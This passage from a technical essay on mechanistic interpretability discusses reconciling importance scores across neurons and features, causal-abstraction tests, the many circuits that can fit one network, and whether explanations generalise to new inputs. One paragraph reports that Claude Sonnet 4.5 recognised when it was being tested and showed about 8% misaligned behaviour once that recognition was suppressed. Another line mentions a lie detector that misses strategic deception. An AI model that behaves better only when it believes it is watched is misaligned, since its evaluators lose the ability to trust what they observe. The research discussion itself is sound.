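| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each cell in the table is the part of a neuron's activation that comes from a feature, multiplied by that neuron's gradient. The summing matrix has one column per cell, as it would for a retailer with totals by product and by shop. However, one forward and one backward pass are enough to calculate every cell, so the totals for a given prompt already agree.

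Ablation scores don't generally fit such a table. A researcher could subtract only feature 1's part from neuron 1, but the separate effects of several such changes add up to their combined effect only if the changes don't interact. Reconciling the scores would be easier to justify in fairly late layers, where Ma and colleagues found that feature effects nearly add up, but it would still need scores fitted to many combinations of features.

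### A case where reconciliation does harm

In the network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$, the exact ablation scores are 1 for each neuron and 1 for all three together. If a researcher nevertheless requires the single scores to sum to the joint score, the gap is $1 - 3 = -2$, and least squares divides it equally:

| | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
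| After reconciliation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The new joint score of 1.5 is impossible, because the ablation only lowers the output from 1 to 0. Reconciliation also raises the total squared error from 0 to 1, because the true scores don't satisfy the constraint. In forecasting, the constraint holds by definition, since national consumption is the sum of regional consumption. In a network, it assumes that the effects of neurons add up, which is false here. Reconciliation therefore removes the gap of −2, which is the interaction between the neurons.

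Weighting doesn't solve the problem. Exact scores have variances of zero, so $W$ has no inverse. If the researcher gives all four scores the same tiny variance, the result is the same as with unweighted least squares.

Keeping the joint score fixed at 1 gives each neuron a score of 1/3, which seems more reasonable because it equals the Shapley value. But the two match only because the three neurons have identical roles. In Sivill and Flach's example, $y = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the single ablation scores are 1, 2 and 2, and the joint score is 3. Fixing the joint score and dividing the gap equally gives 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3, whereas the Shapley values are all 1. The input $x_1$ doesn't interact with the other inputs, and both ablation and the Shapley value give it a score of 1, yet reconciliation reduces its score to 1/3.

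Bias can cause harm even when the constraint is true. Suppose the halves of a block have true scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and a gradient method gives only half of each effect, 0.3 and 0.2. Gradient scores take little compute, so the researcher averages them over thousands of prompts and gets a variance of 0.0001 for each. The researcher estimates the block's score from a smaller number of exact ablations and gets 1.0, which happens to be correct, with a variance of 0.01.

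Weighted reconciliation then lowers the block's score to 0.51 and raises the halves' scores only to 0.305 and 0.205. It changes the correct score the most, because variation between prompts measures random error, not bias. This could easily happen in practice, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that the gradient-based approximation shifted the scores and made them more variable. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a consistent shift.

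### Adjusting scores to match a known total

Researchers already use a simple form of reconciliation for Shapley values at a single level. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train one network to predict the Shapley values of another model's inputs. The predictions often have the wrong sum. The right sum is easy to find, because it is the difference between the model's output with all inputs present and its output with none. They therefore divide the gap equally among the $d$ inputs:

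$$\tilde\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big)$$

Jethani and colleagues prove, using the same right-angled triangle as in forecasting, that this always brings the predictions closer to the true Shapley values unless they already have the right sum. The size of the improvement varies. They compared the average distance from the true values on two datasets:

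| When they adjusted the predictions | Census data (12 inputs) | Bankruptcy data (96 inputs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| Only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Adjusting only after training helped much more with 12 inputs than with 96, as one would expect if a total gives less information about each score when there are more scores, but two datasets are too few to establish this. Including the adjustment in training produced the larger gains. Penalising the gap during training without adjusting the predictions made the predictions slightly less accurate on both datasets.

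*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) extends Shapley values to models that give probabilities for several classes. When the estimated scores don't add up to the required total, it makes larger adjustments to scores that vary more between random samples. The method follows code in SHAP, a popular toolkit for estimating Shapley values. It is close to minimum-trace reconciliation with a fixed total and uncorrelated errors. However, its weights use the variance of a single sample when they should use the variance of the average, so an input with many samples gets too large an adjustment.

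*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) instead builds the constraint into the estimation, so the scores add up to exactly the right total no matter how few samples it uses.

All three methods rely on a total that is known exactly and guaranteed to equal the sum of the true scores. They could be useful for estimating the Shapley values of neurons, but none of them compares two sets of measurements from different levels, each with its own errors.

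### Brégère's proposal

Brégère (2023) came closer to combining the two fields in *On possible links between hierarchical forecasting and interpretable machine learning*, a talk at a workshop on forecast reconciliation. She raised open questions but reported no results. One question was whether hierarchical forecasting could speed up the calculation of Shapley values or predict them for new inputs, since a prediction and its Shapley values already form a small hierarchy.

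Brégère mentioned the top-down approach as an example. In a network, this could mean measuring a block's score on a new prompt and dividing it among the neurons by their average shares on earlier prompts. If the block scores 1.2 and a neuron's average share is 30%, the neuron would get 0.36. This would take little compute, but average shares may not fit individual prompts well, since Li and Subramani found that the most important neurons varied greatly from one example to the next.

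The other question was whether, when regional forecasts sum to the national forecast, the contributions of temperature to the regional forecasts also sum to its contribution to the national one. Brégère thought this natural if every model uses the same temperature. It follows because the Shapley values for a sum of functions are the sums of the values for each function. If each region has its own temperature, the answer should depend on how the national temperature relates to the regional ones.

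The case with shared inputs also arises in a transformer. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, a logit is the sum of the direct contributions from each component, the initial token vector and any constants. Each input word's Shapley values for these contributions therefore sum to its Shapley value for the logit. For example, if the word "keys" contributes 2 to the logit of "are" through one head and 1 through everything else, it contributes 3 in total. This holds however strongly the words interact, provided that every calculation removes words in the same way.

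Brégère also asked what kind of explanation people want at the top level. If a strike lowers French electricity consumption while a heatwave raises Italian consumption, a forecaster could describe both effects or report that Europe's consumption is normal. The same question arises when neurons in a block have opposite effects, because a score of zero for the block can be accurate but leave out what a reader wants to know.

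### Reconciling estimates of causal effects

*Counterfactual Reconciliation* (Cengiz and Tekgüç, 2022) applies reconciliation to causal effects in economics. To estimate how a law affected employment, economists compare actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been without the law. They may do this separately for goods-producing jobs, service jobs and all jobs. The actual figures for goods-producing and service jobs add up to the total, but the estimates may not. Cengiz and Tekgüç adjust the estimates as little as possible to make them add up, then recalculate the law's effects.

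They tested this by pretending that randomly chosen US states had passed a law, so the true effect was zero and any estimated effect was an error. When they used a statistical method that could choose different control variables for each group, reconciliation reduced the overall error by 1.5% to 9.5%. As in forecasting, estimates at some levels became less accurate.

Cengiz and Tekgüç also prove that there is nothing to reconcile if economists use ordinary linear regression with the same explanatory variables for every group and don't transform the outcomes nonlinearly. This resembles two teams averaging a network's scores over the same prompts.

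The economic problem divides an outcome into parts, while the network problem divides a cause. Cengiz and Tekgüç study the effects of one law on jobs in goods and services. Those jobs add up to all jobs with or without the law, so the law's effects on them must add up too. Importance scores for neurons come from ablating each neuron in a separate intervention, and the effects of separate interventions on an outcome need not add up.

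Reconciliation is therefore better justified when researchers study the effects of a single ablation. Suppose one team ablates a neuron and measures the average effect on sentences from four equally common templates, while another team measures the effect on each template separately. The overall effect must equal the average of the four, even if the neuron interacts with every other neuron in the model. The summing matrix would have a row with four entries of 1/4, and if the measurements didn't match, differences between the teams' random samples of sentences could explain why. This would reconcile results for different groups of inputs, but it wouldn't show whether an explanation based on neurons agrees with one based on features or circuits.

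## Choosing between adjusting, measuring again and rejecting

When two explanations of the same behaviour conflict, researchers can adjust the scores, collect more data or reject one of the explanations. Reconciling the scores means assuming that the measurements are slightly wrong. To check whether an explanation itself is wrong, researchers can test it as a causal abstraction.

### Two responses to the same conflict

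| | Reconciliation | Causal abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it takes as given | A constraint that the true scores satisfy | The network's responses to interventions |
| What it produces | Adjusted scores at every level | An error for a coarse model and its map |
| What evidence it needs | Scores from each level and estimates of their errors | New runs of the network with matching interventions |
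| What it can miss | A false constraint, or biased scores that happen to add up | Failures on untested interventions, or a map flexible enough to fit anything |

Adjusting explanations can introduce errors. In the network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$, reconciliation would make correct ablation scores wrong. Nothing there needs adjusting, because the coarse model $Y = G\,n_3$, with $G = n_1 n_2$, passes every causal test.

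Scores can also be wrong when there is no gap between the parts and the whole. Suppose a gradient method underestimates every score by a factor of two, giving 0.3 and 0.2 to the two halves of an MLP block and 0.5 to the whole block. Reconciliation would leave these scores unchanged because they add up. But a coarse model built from them would predict that ablating the block lowers the output by 0.5, and running the ablation would show a fall of 1.

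Reconciliation can work with published averages, while a causal test requires access to the model's activations. However, the researcher needs a reason to believe the constraint used in reconciliation, and a causal test can supply one. If a coarse model that simply adds the units' effects passes the test, their scores should sum. When both methods are possible, it therefore makes sense to run the causal test first.

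### An order for the decisions

1. If the claims answer different questions, restate each one with its own prompts, intervention, reference value and output measure.
2. If the scores are noisy estimates of quantities that do sum, take more samples, or reconcile the scores if that is impractical.
3. If the units interact, report their joint effects as well as their single effects.
4. If the features are artefacts of how the dictionary was trained, replace them and repeat the comparison.
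5. If interventions contradict the coarse model, reject it or narrow it to the inputs where it holds.
6. If both explanations pass, keep both and say what each is for.

The order matters because a remedy can hide a problem that the researcher hasn't checked for yet. Reconciling scores before checking for interactions would remove the interactions from the results. A researcher who rejects a circuit before checking the dictionary could be rejecting it because of an error in the autoencoder.

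*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of failure that have similar remedies. A study may measure something other than what it claims, its estimates may be noisy, even the best explanation of the allowed kind may fit badly, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. More data directly helps only with noisy estimates.

Noise is difficult to tell from interaction using averages alone. Suppose ablating a block lowers a logit difference by 1.0 on one set of prompts, while ablating its halves separately lowers it by 0.8 and 0.6 on another set. The gap of −0.4 could come from the choice of prompts. But if the halves don't interact, the gap should be zero on every prompt, because an ablation has no sampling error once the prompt is fixed. Running all three ablations on the same few prompts would therefore show whether the halves interact.

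Rounding can complicate this test. In a low-precision number format, repeating the same interventions with a different batch size changed Yavuz's results by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A gap of 0.4 logits could be a rounding error. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded both three times this noise and 5% of the whole group's effect.

For a small group of units, researchers can measure the joint effect of every subset. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, on two-step questions like the one about The Lion King. In three small language models, the joint effect of a subset was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' single effects, but only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold. Many interactions too small to detect in pairs may add up in larger groups, so testing pairs doesn't replace measuring the whole group.

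The last option, keeping both explanations, suits cases like Li and Subramani's circuits, where the components recur across tasks and the neurons are more specific to each task. A researcher could use the component circuit to describe what the tasks share, and the neuron circuit to disrupt one task with less effect on the others.

### Narrowing an explanation to the inputs it fits

An explanation that passes 70% of interventions might be roughly right on every input, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. For the second case, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that assigns each input to the causal model that best describes the network on that input.

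In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Some causal models described the network as still holding the numbers separately, while others described it as adding two of them first. The models with separate numbers fitted the early layers, and by layer 11 only a model with the complete sum fitted. In the layers between, every model that made a claim about intermediate steps was only partly accurate, which suggests that the network had reached different stages of the calculation on different inputs.

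To combine the models, Pîslar and colleagues first tested each one by swapping values between pairs of inputs. They then searched for the largest group of inputs on which one model reached a chosen interchange intervention accuracy, assigned that group to the model, and repeated the search with the remaining inputs. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial model that maps inputs directly to the answer. This model is always right but doesn't explain how the network works.

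They call the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models the strength of an explanation. On a second task, which had 64 Boolean expressions, they compared single and combined models at layer 10:

| Required accuracy | Strength of a single model | Strength of a combined model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | About 50% or less | 75% or 88%, for two of the combinations |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

Combining models therefore helps most when the researcher wants high accuracy. On the addition task too, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%.

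These results make narrowing look like a good alternative to rejection, but the method groups inputs by which interventions succeeded, so some groups may reflect luck. An explanation is more convincing if it comes with a rule for which model applies, such as "the network adds the first two numbers first when the first number is at most 3". Researchers can then test the rule on inputs they didn't use to form the groups.

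### When many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many explanations can pass the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fit its activations. In the second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

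| Search | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons | 159 |

The first search alone gave over 45,000 explanations. In the second, both algorithms had perfect matches. One algorithm for XOR might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, while another might check separately whether each input is the only 1. Evidence that the network implements one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out the other.

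Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

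These counts show that the criteria are too weak, but the explanations disagree less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But earlier we saw that $G = n_1 n_2$ and $K = n_1 n_3$ both give exact coarse models of the same network, so neither makes a false prediction. Many of the circuits might also fail a test that disturbs the neurons they leave out.

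*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how setting a neuron's value directly can settle the choice between circuits. Suppose two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only $A$, one with only $B$ and one with both all give the right output. Preferring small circuits eliminates the one with both neurons but gives no reason to choose between the other two. If we set $X$ to 0 but force $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead eliminates the circuit with only $A$. This leaves the circuit with both neurons, which the preference for small circuits would have eliminated.

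Different sets of neurons can also seem like rival explanations because researchers check only whether the model's answer changes. Yavuz overwrote groups of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the intermediate step, which made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. In 17 of those 28 cases, overwriting either of two sets with no neurons in common was enough.

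This needn't mean that the model has two mechanisms. Suppose that overwriting any one of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 logit, and that these effects add up. If the lead is 3.5, overwriting any four neurons changes the answer, so three separate sets can each do it. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons play the same role in both cases. Yavuz found separate sets in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Reporting the size of each neuron's effect avoids choosing arbitrarily between such sets.

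Researchers should also check whether two circuits do the same thing before treating them as alternatives. In the word-copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that internal activations were interchangeable across word frequencies, although the circuits contained different connections. They recommend repeating a search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. But Mahale found that circuits for the Mary and John task also behaved differently, with an agreement of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results may differ because Mahale varied the analysis settings, including the output measure, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words.

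### Whether to require a single explanation

Mahale considers the technical documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems, where contradictory explanations from two competent analysts would be a problem. Mahale proposes accepting an explanation only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of reasonable analyses lead to the same statement, depending on how strict the regulator wants to be. The most common statement about GPT-2 small, at 41%, is far below all three thresholds. The rule tests only whether an explanation is stable, so an explanation that passes could still be false if every analysis shares the same mistake.

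There is also a philosophical reason to want a single explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the computations it performs. On their view, an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's, layer by layer. Giving the same answers therefore wouldn't be enough to make two different algorithms for XOR both fully faithful.

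The steps we compare depend on the level of description. Sun and Toneva argue that comparing explanations requires fixing the variables in advance, which means accepting several valid explanations at different levels. If researchers could choose any variables that made two explanations match, they would treat all networks with the same outputs as having the same explanation. This is similar to the theorem that unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with a network.

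Physicists accept that a system can have more than one valid description. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. It seems reasonable to apply the same standard to neural networks. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, researchers should try to run that intervention. Requiring them to choose would add little if no intervention can distinguish the explanations.

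When the decisive experiment is impractical, researchers need other ways to choose. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recommend explanations that are simple, succeed on new data and are hard to vary, meaning that a small change would make them fit worse or become more complex. They mention a case in which two research teams produced seemingly valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. Success on new data seems the most useful criterion here, because simplicity would have favoured the wrong circuit in the example with $A$ and $B$.

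### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Other researchers think the choice should depend on what an explanation helps people do. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team defended this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that people should judge even attempts at complete reverse engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Nanda (2025) discussed the paper shortly afterwards in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

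The team's argument draws on its own work with sparse autoencoders. In 2024, the researchers made these reconstruct activations more accurately, but found it hard to tell how much the smaller error mattered. They learned more by trying the features on practical problems. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

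In another example, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders gave no better result. A simple direction was enough for this purpose, even though the researchers had no full explanation of the model.

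When a neuron explanation conflicts with a feature explanation, this view would mean keeping the neuron explanation if it helped someone remove an unwanted behaviour, even if the feature explanation had a lower error. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes evaluating interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. By contrast, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks, partly because this makes it easier to work out what is really happening inside them.

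Usefulness is a good guide to how much detail an explanation needs, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT. But the probes did not do significantly better on any layer than on the same layer in copies of BERT with random weights. They might be good enough for someone who only wants to sort reviews, but their success is not evidence of what BERT learned in training.

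### New inputs

A useful explanation can also stop working when the inputs change. The DeepMind team acknowledges this risk with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. It would do well on a test full of such admissions but fail on more strategic deception.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that judged sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. The training data contained no sequences like `())(`, which is valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule.

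All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences. On new ones, some counted brackets and others followed the nesting rule. A few accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket, a rule they didn't follow on familiar sequences. An explanation that these models count brackets could have been useful on every familiar input and still failed on the new ones.

Causal tests on familiar inputs wouldn't fully solve this problem. Li and colleagues found that the effects of ablating attention heads on familiar sequences correlated only weakly with the effects on new ones. They also found heads whose attention tracked whether a sequence was properly nested. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new sequences, but some of the heads worked against it. The heads were therefore good for predicting what a model would do, but strengthening them to enforce the rule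 could have made the model less likely to follow it.

This evidence comes from very small models and an artificial task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for language models. It finds the mechanism a model uses when it answers familiar questions correctly, and predicts that a new answer will be correct if the model uses the same mechanism. Li and colleagues report that, in this work, features with a causal role predicted errors on new inputs better than features without one.

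Researchers who want to rely on an explanation in new situations should test it on inputs that differ from those they used to develop it. For subject-verb agreement, a team could develop a neuron explanation and a feature explanation using three sentence templates, then compare how well each predicts the model's mistakes on a fourth. If the neuron explanation predicts the mistakes better but the feature explanation is easier to read, the team could use the neuron explanation to anticipate errors and the feature explanation for ideas about what to investigate next.
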